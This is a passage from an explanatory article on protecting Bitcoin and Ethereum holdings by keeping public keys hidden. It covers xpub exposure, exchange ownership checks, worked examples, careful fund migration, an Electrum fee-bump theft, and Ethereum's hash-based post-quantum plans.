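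To find child number *i*, software puts c, Q and *i* into a hash function called HMAC-SHA512, which returns 64 bytes. It treats the first half as a number, t, and keeps the second half as the child's own chain code. The child's public key is then

Qᵢ = Q + tG

The owner, who also knows the parent's private key *d*, computes the child's private key as

dᵢ = d + t (mod n)

where n is the number of points on the curve. The two results belong together because multiplying dᵢ by G gives dG + tG, which is Q + tG.

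The toy curve from the first section shows both calculations. Suppose the parent's private key is 2, so its public key is 2G = (2, 10), and the hash gives t = 3. The owner adds 2 and 3 to get the child's private key, 5. Someone with only the xpub computes 3G = (8, 3), adds it to (2, 10), and gets (6, 6), which is 5G. They have found the child's public key without learning either private key.

Anyone who has the xpub of a typical Bitcoin account can calculate the public key of every address in it, including addresses the owner has not used yet. For each key, they run the public calculation twice, once to choose the receiving or change branch and once for the address number. BIP 32 warns that xpubs need more careful handling than ordinary public keys, because anyone who has an xpub and the private key of one of its ordinary children can compute the parent private key.

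A hardware wallet keeps its private keys off the computer, but its companion app has to show the balance even when the device is disconnected. So when the owner sets up the app, the device gives it an xpub, which the app uses to compute the addresses. Some apps then look up each address on a server, which reveals the addresses but not the public keys. Others send the server the whole xpub to get the balance, and the company that runs the server can then compute every public key in the account.

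Owners also give out xpubs themselves. Tax software and portfolio trackers use them to find all of a customer's transactions. An online shop may keep one on its web server to show each buyer a new payment address. People who set up a shared wallet usually exchange xpubs.

Zach Herbert, chief executive of the hardware wallet maker Foundation, has pointed out that this matters for bunker mode because a fresh address in the same account may be hidden from the public but not from a party that has the xpub. Geudens reports that BIP-360, a proposed Bitcoin upgrade, similarly warns that xpubs and wallet descriptors (text that sets out an account's keys and spending rules) reveal vulnerable public keys.

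A public key on a company's server is much less exposed than one on the ledger. A thief would have to work at the company, break into it or buy its stolen data before they could attack the key. This gives real protection against strangers, but it depends on the company's security, which the owner can't inspect.

An xpub covers only part of a wallet. Child keys numbered 2^31 and above are called hardened. BIP 32 derives them by hashing the parent's private key instead of its public key, so nobody can compute them from an xpub. Bitcoin wallets normally use a hardened step for each account, so someone with the first account's xpub can't compute the second account's keys, even though the same recovery phrase restores both. Many Ethereum wallets number their accounts with ordinary steps, so a single xpub can cover all of them.

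No explorer shows who has received an xpub, so the owner has to find out what every app, tracker, tax program and shared wallet they have used received. A wallet's privacy policy or technical documentation should say whether the app sends xpubs to a server. An account passes if its xpub has never left devices the owner controls. After closing an account with a service, the owner should assume the service still has the xpub unless it confirms deletion.

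### Ownership checks by exchanges

Under Regulation (EU) 2023/1113, European exchanges must assess whether a customer owns or controls a self-hosted address, meaning one that no company manages, in certain transfers above €1,000. Geudens explains that guidance from the European Banking Authority permits several methods. They have very different effects on the public key:

| How the customer proves ownership | Who can read the public key afterwards |
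|---|---|
| Makes a small transfer from the address | Everyone |
| Signs a message | The exchange |
| Displays the address | Nobody new |
| Submits an xpub, which Coinbase accepts for Bitcoin | The exchange, for every address in the account |

The small transfer can do the most damage because it publishes the public key of an address that may later receive much larger sums. According to Geudens, Coinbase's instructions tell European customers to send the test deposit from the address they want to verify. For Bitcoin, they add that customers can avoid repeating the test by sending future funds to the same address. If a customer verifies a new bc1q address with a €5 deposit and later withdraws 1 BTC to it, the whole bitcoin is exposed as soon as it arrives. A customer who submits an xpub can use new addresses for later withdrawals, but the exchange can then compute the public key behind each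 one.

Geudens blames European regulation for this, which is only partly fair. He says the guidance also lets customers display the address or use any other sufficiently reliable method. Neither has to involve a signature, and exchanges decide which methods to offer. Customers who have signed have lost a layer of protection, but so far they haven't lost any money.

Owners should go through their past deposits and withdrawals at each exchange and note which outside addresses they verified, and how. A test transfer will already have shown up on the explorer, but a signed message or an xpub will not have, and customers may have forgotten a request that took thirty seconds to approve.

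### Three worked cases

Marta has saved 0.8 BTC in a phone wallet that creates Taproot addresses by default. It arrived in four payments, each to a new address. She has never spent any of it or shared an xpub, and the explorer shows nothing sent from any of the four addresses.

All of Marta's bitcoin is exposed. Her addresses start with bc1p, so each public key has been on the ledger since the payment arrived. She would pass Wise's test because her wallet has never signed a transaction, and she has followed the old advice to use each address once, but neither protects Taproot addresses like hers. With less than one bitcoin spread over four keys, she is a poor target while an attack remains expensive, and Drake has not asked small holders to act yet. She could start by checking whether her wallet can create bc1q addresses, so that at least her next payment goes to an address that reveals only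 a hash of the public key.

Daniel uses Ethereum every day. He has three accounts in a browser wallet and looks up each one on Ethereum and on Base, the only other chain he has used.

| Account | Balance | Transactions sent on Ethereum | Transactions sent on Base | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 3 ETH and 8,000 USDC | 412 | 95 | Exposed |
| Savings | 12 ETH | 0 | 2 | Exposed |
| Reserve | 6 ETH | 0 | 0 | No exposure found |

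Daniel expected his everyday account to fail, but not his savings account, because he remembers never moving the ether in it. Two years ago he tried Base with a few dollars from that savings account, and the two signatures he made there revealed the public key for his 12 ETH as well.

The one outgoing transfer in the reserve account's token list is spam, since it moved zero tokens to an address he doesn't know. He has never used the account to log in to a website. When he withdrew the ether from an exchange, he only had to show the address to prove he owned it. His wallet software holds the private keys itself and looks up balances by address, and he has never given anyone an xpub. As far as he can tell, the account's public key is hidden. That leaves 15 of his 21 ETH exposed, along with all his USDC.

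Ingrid has 2.5 BTC at three bc1q addresses in one account on her hardware wallet. In 2024 she gave the account's xpub to a tax program. Her wallet's app also sends the xpub to the manufacturer's server, according to the app's documentation.

| Address | Received | Sent | Balance | Result on the explorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 BTC | 0 | 1.2 BTC | Pass |
| B | 1.0 BTC | 0 | 1.0 BTC | Pass |
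| C | 0.5 BTC | 0.2 BTC | 0.3 BTC | Fail |

Address C received two payments, and Ingrid has spent one of them, so the public key protecting the remaining 0.3 BTC is visible to everyone. The public keys for her other 2.2 BTC are hidden from the public, but the tax company and the manufacturer can both compute them. Only elliptic-curve cryptography protects her coins from either company or anyone who steals their data.

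Moving the 0.3 BTC to a fresh address in the same account would hide its public key from everyone except the two companies. If she moved it to a new account under the same recovery phrase, the tax program couldn't derive the new keys because of the hardened step. But if she added that account to the same app, the app would send the new xpub to the manufacturer too. To keep the new xpub from both companies, she would have to track the account with software that runs on her own computer and gets its data from her own node.

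## How to move funds to an unused address and spend from it

Sending exposed coins to an unused address takes a few minutes and often costs less than a dollar. But it is easy to lose the coins permanently by miscopying a backup or pasting the wrong address.

### Whether to move at all

Drake warned that "a rushed migration would do more harm than good". Buterin has said that botched migrations cost him more than hacks did. He co-founded Ethereum, so most holders shouldn't expect to handle a migration better than he did. His losses are good evidence of the risk of moving funds, but not of how likely the elliptic curve is to fail.

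Stone wrote on 8 December that ordinary holders had nothing to move that day, and that fake "migration" offers were the bigger danger. A genuine move involves only the owner's wallet software. There is no website to register with, no new coin to claim and no official deadline.

In early December, Drake said that moving funds might be worthwhile for custodians and for holders with more than about $10 million or 50 BTC, according to EconoTimes. These two figures don't match. At the price of $56,109 that Basis Desk displayed on 3 December, 50 BTC was worth $2.8 million, while $10 million was about 178 BTC. Basis Desk gives only the dollar figure and says individuals with less need not act. Both accounts are second-hand, and someone with 100 BTC can't tell from them whether they are above Drake's threshold.

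The 50 BTC figure may come from the early mining rewards, many of which still sit in lots of 50 behind exposed keys. A thief would have many of those to attack before anything smaller was worth the effort. If that was Drake's reasoning, the threshold applies to each key, not each person. An owner with 60 BTC spread evenly over ten keys has only 6 BTC behind each, which makes them a much less attractive target than someone with 60 BTC behind one key.

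Waiting is also risky, because many people might try to move their funds at the same time. A Bitcoin block has room for about 7,000 simple payments, or roughly a million a day. If someone demonstrated a break and ten million owners each sent one transaction, the last of them would wait about ten days, and fees would rise sharply.

Small holders can avoid most of this trade-off by setting up a new account, testing its backup and having all new payments sent there, while leaving their old coins where they are. If the news gets worse, they will only need to transfer the old coins. Owners whose holdings exceed either of Drake's figures have a stronger case for moving now, provided they do each step carefully. Exchange customers can't do any of this for coins the exchange holds, and withdrawing them just to practise bunker mode would replace a speculative risk with the everyday risk of losing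 a recovery phrase.

### Setting up the new address

The owner can open a new account under the existing recovery phrase or start again with a new phrase. A new account is usually the better choice because the old backup already covers it. Even a thief who broke the old account's keys couldn't work back to the phrase, because the wallet uses hash functions to get from the phrase to the keys. (On Ethereum, a new account under the same phrase may still be within reach of anyone who has the wallet's xpub.)

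The owner needs a new phrase if somebody else might know or could guess the old one. This applies to any phrase that the owner has photographed, typed into a website or stored online, and to any phrase that came from faulty software, such as the mobile wallets behind the "Ill Bloom" thefts, disclosed in July 2026.

A 12-word phrase normally represents 128 random bits, far too many for anyone to guess. But if a wallet's random number generator could start from only 2^32 values, the wallet could produce only about 4.3 billion phrases. A thief could use a computer to go through all of them, calculate the addresses and look for those that hold money. Hiding the public key would give no protection, because the thief would start from each possible private key and calculate its address. Moving funds from a sound wallet to an unused address in a faulty one would therefore leave the owner much worse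 off.

The Ill Bloom victims lost about $7,300 per account on average. A thief who can guess phrases with little computation has no reason to ignore small wallets, so Drake's size threshold doesn't apply here. Moving funds to a new account under the same weak phrase doesn't help. The owner needs a new phrase generated by different software, preferably on a well-established hardware wallet. Some hardware wallets let the owner add randomness by rolling dice, and 50 rolls of a fair six-sided die provide about 129 bits.

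On Bitcoin, the owner also has to choose an address type that hides the public key. Wallets usually list this type as "Native SegWit", and its addresses start with bc1q. Taproot addresses, which start with bc1p, do not hide the key. Ethereum's ordinary accounts all hide their keys in the same way, so the owner doesn't have to choose a type.

The owner should then write any new phrase on paper or metal, in order, and keep two copies in different places. Before sending money, they need to test that the backup works:

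1. Write down the new account's first receiving address.
2. Enter the phrase from the written copy into a second hardware wallet, not into a website or an ordinary computer.
3. Open the same account there and compare the whole address.

The address is calculated from the private key in a fixed way, so if the backup produces the same address, it can also produce the key that spends the funds. This check needs no signature. A common alternative is to wipe the original device and restore it, but this is dangerous if the phrase already controls other money, because a mistake in the written copy would then lose everything. Some hardware wallets have a safer check, in which the owner re-enters the words and the device compares them with the stored ones.

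### The test payment and the full transfer

A small payment to the new address tests whether the owner has copied it correctly. The owner should compare every character with the address on the hardware wallet's screen, since malware on the computer can replace a copied address. They should then wait until a block explorer shows the payment as confirmed.

Sending the test money back would prove that the new wallet can sign, but the signature would expose the public key, so the owner would have to start again with another unused address. Anyone who wants to practise signing can use a second address in the new account for the test and keep the first one for storage. Spending from one address doesn't publicly reveal the other's public key.

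A test payment can also expose the public key of the address it is sent from. This doesn't matter if that key is already public, as with Daniel's savings account. But if an owner is moving money out of a hidden address, for example because a company has the account's xpub, a test payment could expose the key while most of the money is still there. The owner can avoid this by sending the test amount from another wallet.

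The full transfer should take everything from the old address. Wallets often have a "send max" button that subtracts the fee automatically. Someone with a large holding may prefer to split it between several new addresses, so that a later payment from one does not expose the public keys of the others. It is best not to combine coins from unrelated old addresses in a single Bitcoin transaction, since that publicly reveals that they have the same owner.

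Once the transfer is confirmed, the new address should show the full amount received and nothing sent, and the old one should be empty. The owner then has to replace the old address wherever someone might still use it, such as at an exchange, with an employer or in a friend's contacts. They should also keep the old phrase, because late payments may still arrive at the old address.

Binance did this on a very large scale in December. On 5 December it announced that it would move coins to keys never exposed on the blockchain, and the next day it published ten destination addresses, according to Rivas (2026) in *Binance Moves $15.8 Billion in Bitcoin. How Real Is the Quantum Threat?* By 7 December eight of them held about 340,526 BTC, including test amounts, or 1.7% of all bitcoin in circulation. One transfer of almost exactly 38,000 BTC, worth nearly $1.8 billion, cost 2,350 satoshis (hundred-millionths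 of a bitcoin) in fees, or about $1.09. Bitcoin's fees depend on how much data a transaction contains, so large holders pay no more than small ones for the same kind of transfer.

The old Binance wallet that Rivas traced once held nearly 248,598 BTC and was down to about 0.04 BTC. The new addresses use hashed SegWit, and each held between 23,017 and 66,000 BTC. The first withdrawal from the largest will expose the public key for about $3 billion, unless Binance moves the whole balance in the same transaction.

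Binance called the move "standard address management practice across the industry", as quoted in The Rupture Brief's *Binance Moves About $15 Billion in Bitcoin* (2026), and told customers they didn't need to do anything. Galaxy Research counted a 3.7% fall in exposed bitcoin that week, to just under 7 million. That is at most about 270,000 BTC, less than Binance alone moved. Either other owners exposed more coins in the same week, or the count did not yet include all the coins Binance had moved.

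### Spending on Bitcoin

When an owner pays someone from an unused Bitcoin address, the same transaction can move the remaining funds to a new address. Both transfers take effect together, so this meets Drake's request to sweep in the same block without any extra work.

Ingrid, from the earlier example, has 1.2 BTC at address A, 1 BTC at address B and 0.3 BTC at address C, whose public key is already exposed. If she wants to pay 0.1 BTC, she should use C. The payment exposes no new key, and the change goes to a new address, D, whose public key is hidden. The transaction would cost about 846 satoshis, or 47 cents, at the rate of 6 satoshis per unit of data that Basis Desk displayed on 3 December. That would leave 0.19999154 BTC at D and nothing at C.

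To pay 0.5 BTC, Ingrid has to use one of the hidden addresses. Suppose the 1 BTC at B arrived in two payments, of 0.6 and 0.4 BTC. Many wallets would spend only the 0.6, since it covers the payment, and leave the 0.4 at an address whose public key the transaction exposes. She therefore needs to select both coins herself, using a feature usually called "coin control". The second coin adds about 23 cents to the fee. Address A isn't used, so its key stays hidden.

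Before signing, she should check that the change address starts with bc1q and belongs to her. A hardware wallet normally recognises its own change address, so she should stop if it warns that the address is unknown.

### Spending on Ethereum

An Ethereum transaction from an ordinary account normally does one thing, such as sending ether or moving one kind of token. Emptying an account with ether and three tokens therefore takes at least four transactions, and the first exposes the public key for the whole account.

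Suppose Farid has a storage account that has never signed anything. It holds 10 ETH and three tokens worth a dollar each: 20,000 USDC, 6,000 DAI and 2,000 USDT. At $1,576 per ether, the price Basis Desk displayed on 3 December, the account is worth $43,760. He needs to pay a builder 500 USDC.

He can create a new account and prepare all the transfers before sending any of them. He then sends the most valuable first and the builder's payment last, holding back 0.01 ETH to cover transaction fees. If he pays the builder first and leaves the rest for the weekend, $43,260 sits behind an exposed key for days.

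| Order | Transaction | Fee | Left behind the exposed key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,500 USDC to the new account | 26 cents | $24,260 |
| 2 | 9.99 ETH to the new account | 8 cents | $8,516 |
| 3 | 6,000 DAI to the new account | 26 cents | $2,516 |
| 4 | 2,000 USDT to the new account | 26 cents | $516 |
| 5 | 500 USDC to the builder | 26 cents | about $15 |

The fees are based on 21,000 units of gas, Ethereum's measure of computation, for sending ether and about 65,000 for moving a token. Each unit costs 2.5 billionths of an ether, the rate on Basis Desk's page. The five fees total about $1.11. The 0.01 ETH that Farid held back would cover them even if they rose tenfold, and afterwards he can send most of the remaining $15 to the new account or abandon it.

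Ethereum processes an account's transactions in the order of their nonces. If the first transaction's fee is too low, it delays the other four. Farid should therefore set a generous fee on all five and send them within seconds of each other. They will often enter the same block, but this isn't guaranteed, so the order still matters.

Wallets that support EIP-7702 can combine all five steps in one transaction, so that either everything moves or nothing does. Farid's authorisation would give the contract it names control over his whole account, so he should only use a contract that comes with a wallet he trusts.

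He could also sweep less often by keeping a second account for everyday spending. Each time he empties the storage account, he can send a few months' spending money to the everyday account and the rest to a new storage account. The everyday account's public key will soon be exposed, but the account will hold only a small sum.

### The wait before confirmation

A transaction takes effect only when a block includes it. After the owner presses "send", the wallet broadcasts the transaction to nodes, which pass it on and keep it in a public queue until then. During this wait, anyone can obtain the public key while the funds are still at the old address. A thief who could calculate the private key quickly enough might sign a competing transaction and offer a higher fee to get it included first.

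| | Bitcoin | Ethereum |
|---|---|---|
| Average time between blocks | 10 minutes | 12 seconds |
| Typical wait with a good fee | 10 to 20 minutes | Under half a minute |
| Wait with a fee that is too low | Hours or days | Minutes to days |
| Time until a reversal is very unlikely | About an hour | About 15 minutes |

Bitcoin's blocks arrive at random intervals, so some waits are much longer than the average. About one block in 20 takes more than half an hour, and about one in 400 takes more than an hour.

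Sweeping at once only helps if an attack takes longer than this wait for confirmation. If secp256k1 has fallen to 85 bits of security, as Drake guesses, a machine as fast as the whole Bitcoin mining network would need about 12.5 hours per key. An attacker could then steal funds left behind for a day, but not funds swept within ten minutes. At 80 bits, the same machine would need 23 minutes, and about one Bitcoin block in ten takes longer than that. Farid's transfers on Ethereum would still be safe. If an attack took only a few seconds, spending would be dangerous on both chains, and the hash would protect only funds that were not moved.

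An owner can shorten the wait by paying a higher fee. They can also keep the transaction out of the public queue by sending it privately to a company that produces blocks or forwards transactions to block producers. Other people then don't see the key until the block appears, and by then the funds have moved. But the company sees the key immediately, so the owner must trust it not to attack the key or share the transaction.

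Private submission works better on Ethereum than on Bitcoin. Specialist companies assemble most Ethereum blocks, and some accept a group of transactions on the condition that all go into the same block, which would suit Farid's five transfers. On Bitcoin, the owner may have to wait for a particular mining company to find a block. If that company has 5% of the network's computing power, the average wait is 200 minutes instead of ten. Some services also release a transaction to the public queue if it has waited too long, so an owner should check the terms first.

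### How a fee increase paid a thief

An owner whose sweep is stuck in the queue will want to raise the fee, which wallets call a fee bump. In October 2026 a thief exploited fee bumping in Electrum, a popular Bitcoin wallet. Onchain Diary's *Electrum 4.8.3* describes the theft, drawing on the advisory Electrum published on 24 October.

Electrum gets its ledger data from a server instead of keeping its own copy. Before version 4.8.3, it did not check the signatures on unconfirmed transactions that the server reported. The thief ran a server that withheld a user's payment from the network and put a different transaction in the wallet's history, one that would pay the thief. The network would have rejected this fake because it had no valid signature, but to the user it looked like their own payment, stuck waiting for confirmation.

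If the user then bumped the fee, Electrum made a new version of the fake transaction and signed it with the user's key. The network accepted this new version because the signature was valid. The thief never learned the private key or had to break any cryptography.

In both reported cases, the thief's address ended in the same four characters as the correct one, so the common habit of comparing only the end of an address would miss the switch. The first user, who wrote to Electrum on 11 October, noticed it before signing. The second lost funds after approving a fee bump and reported the loss on 18 October. Nobody has disclosed the amount.

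Electrum 4.8.3 checks the signatures on any unconfirmed transaction that appears to spend the wallet's own coins, and rejects the transaction if they are invalid. Users should download the update only from Electrum's site and verify the developers' signature on the file. This version still doesn't fully check unconfirmed payments from elsewhere, so an owner moving coins with Electrum should wait for the test payment to confirm before sending the rest.

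A fee bump is a new transaction, so the owner should check the full address and amount again, ideally on a hardware wallet's screen. Owners who run their own server don't need to trust a stranger's. A server that withholds a payment creates a further problem for bunker mode, because it has already received the public key in that payment. Even if the ledger shows no outgoing transaction, the owner should treat the address as exposed and move everything left there.

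### Why old coins moved in December

Binance and other holders moved coins that week. Nearly 28,000 BTC, worth about $1.2 billion, left wallets dormant for at least seven years, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Old Bitcoin Wallets Move $1.2 Billion, Rattling Crypto Market* (2026). The four early wallets that became active after the NSA's announcement did so in the same week.

Binance published a reason for its transfers, but no published explanation establishes why the dormant coins moved. Their owners may have been protecting them in case someone broke the elliptic-curve cryptography. They may also have been moving an inheritance, replacing an old wallet, or selling, since bitcoin fell by about 17% between 3 and 6 December. A thief who had calculated the private keys would leave the same kind of record.

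December's transfers show how hard it would be to interpret the warning Drake hoped to get from Satoshi's coins. A careful owner might move coins to a new hashed address, and a seller might deposit them at an exchange, but a thief could do either. The source address gives a better clue. If its public key had never appeared anywhere before the coins moved, breaking the curve alone could not explain the transfer, and someone most likely used the original private key.

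## What hidden public keys do not protect, and what has to replace them

An owner who has moved every coin to an unused address still depends on people who haven't done so. Coins have a price only while others want them, and the owner can spend them only on a working network. Critics of bunker mode have raised both problems.

### If thieves can take other people's coins

Taylor Monahan, a security researcher known for tracing wallet thefts, argued that if anyone could break an exposed key, all coins would lose their value, including those whose public keys are hidden. The sums involved make this plausible. At $56,109 each, the 7.12 million exposed bitcoin that Glassnode counted in November were worth about $400 billion. A thief could push the price down without selling many of them, because other owners would start selling as soon as they saw the coins move.

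How right she is depends on how hard it is to break a key. Suppose a government needs several weeks to break one. A few very large wallets are emptied, and the price falls by 60%. Someone with 1 BTC behind a hidden key keeps 40% of its former value, while the owners of the emptied wallets have nothing. But if an attack takes seconds on rented computers, exchanges lose their reserves and stop trading, and nobody can make an ordinary payment without exposing a key to thieves. Coins behind hidden keys would then be worth very little unless the network changed its rules.

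Prices can also fall without any theft. On 3 December, the day after the NSA's warning, bitcoin dropped to $50,800, its lowest since August 2024. Stone (2026), in *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning, and Who Is Upgrading*, attributes the drop to the warning, although the agencies had not mentioned bitcoin and nobody had shown an attack on it. He adds that the market was already weak. Interest rates had risen, and investors had withdrawn a net $6.2 billion from American bitcoin funds in November.

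Bitcoin had stood at $73,371 on 12 November, according to the ticker on Basis Desk's *Ethlabs Proposes Ethereum Post-Quantum Pivot for 2027* (2026), and the same site showed $64,278 four days later. About two-fifths of the fall to $50,800 therefore came more than two weeks before the warning. Ingrid's 2.5 BTC lost about $56,000 over the whole period, and the coins behind her hidden keys fell by the same percentage as the rest.

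### Funds that an owner cannot hide

Bunker mode works only when the owner has the one key that controls the funds. That rules out coins at an exchange, in a bitcoin fund or on loan to a company. It also can't protect bitcoin in a public channel on Lightning, a network for small, fast payments, because the two parties announce the channel's public keys when they open it.

Hiding a holder's public key does not protect the value of their tokens if a thief can break the issuer's key. The issuer of a dollar-backed token usually keeps administrator keys that can create tokens, freeze accounts or replace the contract's code. Suppose Farid moves 20,000 such tokens to an account that has never signed, and a thief then breaks the issuer's exposed key and creates a billion more. Farid still has 20,000 tokens, but the dollars in the issuer's reserve now have to cover far more tokens than before. The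 issuer could stop all transfers, replace the key and honour only the balances recorded before the theft. Until it did, Farid's tokens might trade well below a dollar.

Rollups, cheaper networks that process transactions outside Ethereum and record the results on it, have a similar weakness. A user's funds on a rollup are backed by ether or tokens locked in a contract on Ethereum. Some of these contracts release funds when they receive a valid mathematical proof, and many such proofs use BN254, the curve the Ethereum Foundation now considers insecure.

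| Holding | What the owner can hide | What remains outside their control |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange balance, fund shares or a loan to a company | Nothing | The company's wallets |
| Staked ether | The key of the withdrawal address | The validator's key, which a thief could use to reduce the stake |
| Coins lent through a contract | The key of the account that holds the receipt | The contract's administrator keys |
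| Dollar-backed tokens | The key of the account that holds them | The issuer's administrator keys |
| Funds on a rollup | The key of the account on the rollup | The rollup's proofs and administrator keys |

### When the network depends on the curve

Eli Ben-Sasson, co-founder of the blockchain company StarkWare, objected that people in bunker mode would need new wallets before they could spend again, and that Ethereum's consensus signatures and data commitments would also fail. Both points are correct, though he has an interest in Ethereum adopting hash-based methods because he helped invent a type of hash-based proof that StarkWare uses.

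The consensus signatures are the BLS signatures validators use to vote on blocks. Ethereum treats a block as final once validators with two-thirds of the stake have approved it. A thief who could sign for more than a third of the stake could stop blocks from becoming final, and one who could sign for two-thirds could finalise a false version of recent history. The thief could block or reverse payments but could not spend from an account with a hidden key, because nodes would still reject any payment without a valid signature from the paying account.

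Each validator has its own BLS key, so taking control of a third of the stake would be slow while attacks are expensive. If all 814,177 validators had equal stakes, an attacker would have to break about 271,000 keys. An attacker who started with the largest validators would need fewer.

The data commitments, known as KZG commitments, may be easier to undermine. Rollups publish large amounts of data on Ethereum, and a commitment is a short value that lets nodes check pieces of the data without downloading it all. Everyone uses the same public curve points, which volunteers computed from a secret number that none of them knows. The points include the secret number times G, just like a public key, so someone who could solve the curve problem could recover the secret. They would need to do this only once, and could then make nodes accept false data, which would mainly harm people with funds on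 rollups. *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum* is too optimistic when it describes this setup as secure, even against quantum computers, provided that at least one volunteer destroyed their part of the secret. The attack would work even if all of them had.

Bitcoin doesn't share these two problems. Its miners compete by computing hashes, and nodes can agree on the order of blocks without using an elliptic curve. If secp256k1 were broken, Bitcoin would keep producing blocks, even if many of the transactions in them were stealing coins.

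### Why bunker mode needs a way out

Ben-Sasson's point about new wallets applies to both currencies. If an attack takes less time than confirming a transaction, even an immediate sweep is unsafe, and the owner has to leave the coins where they are until the network accepts a different kind of signature. This is why Drake says a safe exit needs "post-AI cryptography".

Haseeb Qureshi, a partner at the crypto investment firm Dragonfly, supported Drake's call at first. On 9 October he argued that migration was no real solution and that the networks themselves should act. These positions are compatible, because moving coins to unused addresses gives an owner time, but no individual can change Bitcoin's or Ethereum's rules. His later position does shift responsibility from holders to the networks. If a network relies on bunker mode, every holder has to carry out a risky transfer correctly, perhaps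 several times.

Drake wants signatures made entirely from hashes, which would end the need for bunker mode. Leslie Lamport invented the simplest version in the 1970s. To sign a single "yes" or "no", Alice first picks two secret random numbers and publishes the hash of each. She then reveals the first number to sign "yes" or the second to sign "no". Anyone can hash the revealed number and compare the result with the published hash, but only someone who could reverse the hash could sign in her name, so she doesn't need to hide the published hashes.

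To sign a transaction, Alice first hashes it to 256 bits, then reveals one number from each of 256 such pairs. Her public key doesn't need to be hidden because it consists of 512 hashes, and a thief who reads it faces the same task as one who looks at an unused address.

With 32-byte numbers, this signature takes 8,192 bytes, compared with about 64 for ECDSA. Alice has to discard the key after one use, because a second signature would reveal both numbers in many of the pairs. Modern schemes make the signatures shorter and place a very large number of one-time keys under a single hash, so an owner can sign repeatedly from one address.

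### Ethereum's plan

Ethereum's proposed replacement is called PQAI, for "post-quantum, post-AI". According to EconoTimes, it would replace all three vulnerable parts with hash-based methods and formally verify each implementation, meaning that software would check a mathematical proof that the code meets its specification. Verification matters because the new code would replace code that has protected billions of dollars for years, and a bug in it could cause the losses that the upgrade is supposed to prevent.

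| Part of Ethereum | Today | Under PQAI |
|---|---|---|
| Account signatures | ECDSA | Signatures based on Keccak |
| Validators' votes | BLS signatures | Signatures based on Keccak, combined by hash-only proofs |
| Checks on rollup data | KZG commitments | Hash-based sampling |

The signatures on validators' votes are the hardest to replace. Validators now use BLS signatures, which take 96 bytes each, and nodes can merge hundreds of thousands of them into one. The planned hash-based signatures take about 3,000 bytes each and can't be merged this way. If all 814,177 validators each sent one, the signatures would take up about 2.4 gigabytes in every 6.4-minute round. Ethereum's developers are building a program called leanVM to replace a large batch of signatures with a short proof that all of them were valid. According to *Post-quantum cryptography on Ethereum*, this should compress the data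 250-fold, which would reduce it to about 10 megabytes per round.

Users' signatures need similar treatment. Each can be up to 6 kilobytes, according to Basis Desk's *Vitalik Buterin Endorses leanPCS for Ethereum Quantum Defense* (2026). On 16 November Buterin backed a proposal to combine such data outside the blockchain, so that nodes would store a short proof instead of every signature.

The timetable for PQAI is still uncertain. Ethereum changes its rules through scheduled upgrades called forks. On 2 December, EconoTimes reported that PQAI was planned for a fork with the working name I*, but that developers might move it to an earlier fork, Hegotá. Two days later, developers dropped Hegotá's main feature, FOCIL, which would have made it harder for block producers to exclude transactions. Basis Desk's *Ethereum Core Devs Drop FOCIL from Hegotá Fork* (2026) reports that they did so to concentrate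 on post-quantum security, especially new account signatures under a proposal called EIP-8141. This makes an earlier date for account signatures more likely, but it doesn't mean that all of PQAI has moved to Hegotá.

Ethlabs, a group that works on Ethereum's design, wants to go faster and finish in 2027. To free up developers, it offered to withdraw its own proposal for shorter intervals between blocks. But EconoTimes' *Monnot Says Ethlabs Sets pqai27 as Top 2027 Priority* (2026) reported in mid-November that the others involved had not agreed to make the 2027 plan a network priority. The Ethereum Foundation's internal deadline for validators, accounts and data commitments is 2029. The mid-2028 target for signatures falls between the two, and Ethereum's developers have not committed to any of these dates.

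EIP-8141 would let each account choose its own signature scheme, so owners could switch schemes without waiting for the rest of the network. An owner whose public key is already exposed could keep the same address and replace the key behind it. This works only if the owner acts before a thief does and the old key can no longer control the account. Owners with hidden public keys would have more time, but they would also have to switch before they could spend freely.

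Solana, another large blockchain, plans to use a similar idea sooner. Stone reports that its developers want owners to be able to register a backup key by 31 March 2027 without changing their address. If today's signatures fail, the network could switch to the backup keys. Owners would have to register before then, because afterwards a thief could forge an owner's signature and register a backup key too.

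### Hashes or lattices

Ethereum could have chosen smaller signatures. The main alternative uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The grid's description is public, but finding a grid point unusually close to a given position is believed to be very hard, even for a quantum computer. *(Post-Quantum) Cryptographic Right Answers* (Valsorda, October 2026) recommends a lattice scheme called ML-DSA-44 to software developers. Its signatures take 2,420 bytes, while the smallest in NIST's 2024 hash-based standard take 7,856.

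Buterin prefers hashes, in line with his October advice to depend less on cryptography that AI might weaken. Lattice schemes work because their points can be added together, and mathematicians can study that structure as they do with curves. To keep keys small, practical schemes such as ML-DSA add more structure by generating a large grid from a short list of numbers. EconoTimes reports that Drake considers curves, lattices and other algebraic systems especially vulnerable to AI.

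Some hash functions also have a lot of algebraic structure. Poseidon, which the Ethereum Foundation had been studying for years, uses arithmetic that lets proofs about it take little computation. Danga (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation researchers pick one hash 'to rule them all'* that the Foundation's researchers compared it with four others in November and recommended Keccak-256. They wanted "the largest public body of cryptanalysis" and a wide safety margin. They rejected the much faster BLAKE3 because fewer people had tried to break it and it mixes its input for only seven rounds. Ethereum already uses Keccak for addresses, so every hidden key depends on it today. But a break of Keccak would now compromise the signatures, votes and data checks as well.

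Six days after that recommendation appeared, on 30 November, Anthropic published four papers on lattices. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind ML-DSA and the related standard ML-KEM in "quasi-polynomial" time, which means that the work grows far more slowly with key size than it does with earlier methods. But a number of steps that grows slowly can still start very high. In an invented example, the old method takes 2^(0.3n) steps for a key of size n, and the new one takes 2^(10 (log₂ n)²).

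| Key size n | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^307 | 2^1000 |
| 4,096 | 2^1229 | 2^1440 |
| 16,384 | 2^4915 | 2^1960 |

The new method is faster here only for the largest key. Anthropic described its real result similarly in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, saying that the method is faster only for keys much larger than anyone uses and "dramatically slower" than existing methods at practical sizes. Its researchers tried and failed to turn the method into a practical threat.

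Drake worries about the constants, which have tended to fall over time in cryptanalysis. If the 10 in the invented formula fell to 1, the new method would take 2^100 steps at size 1,024 and easily beat the old one. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers, took a middle position in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The panel found that the result doesn't break either standard, expected the attack to improve, and advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography.

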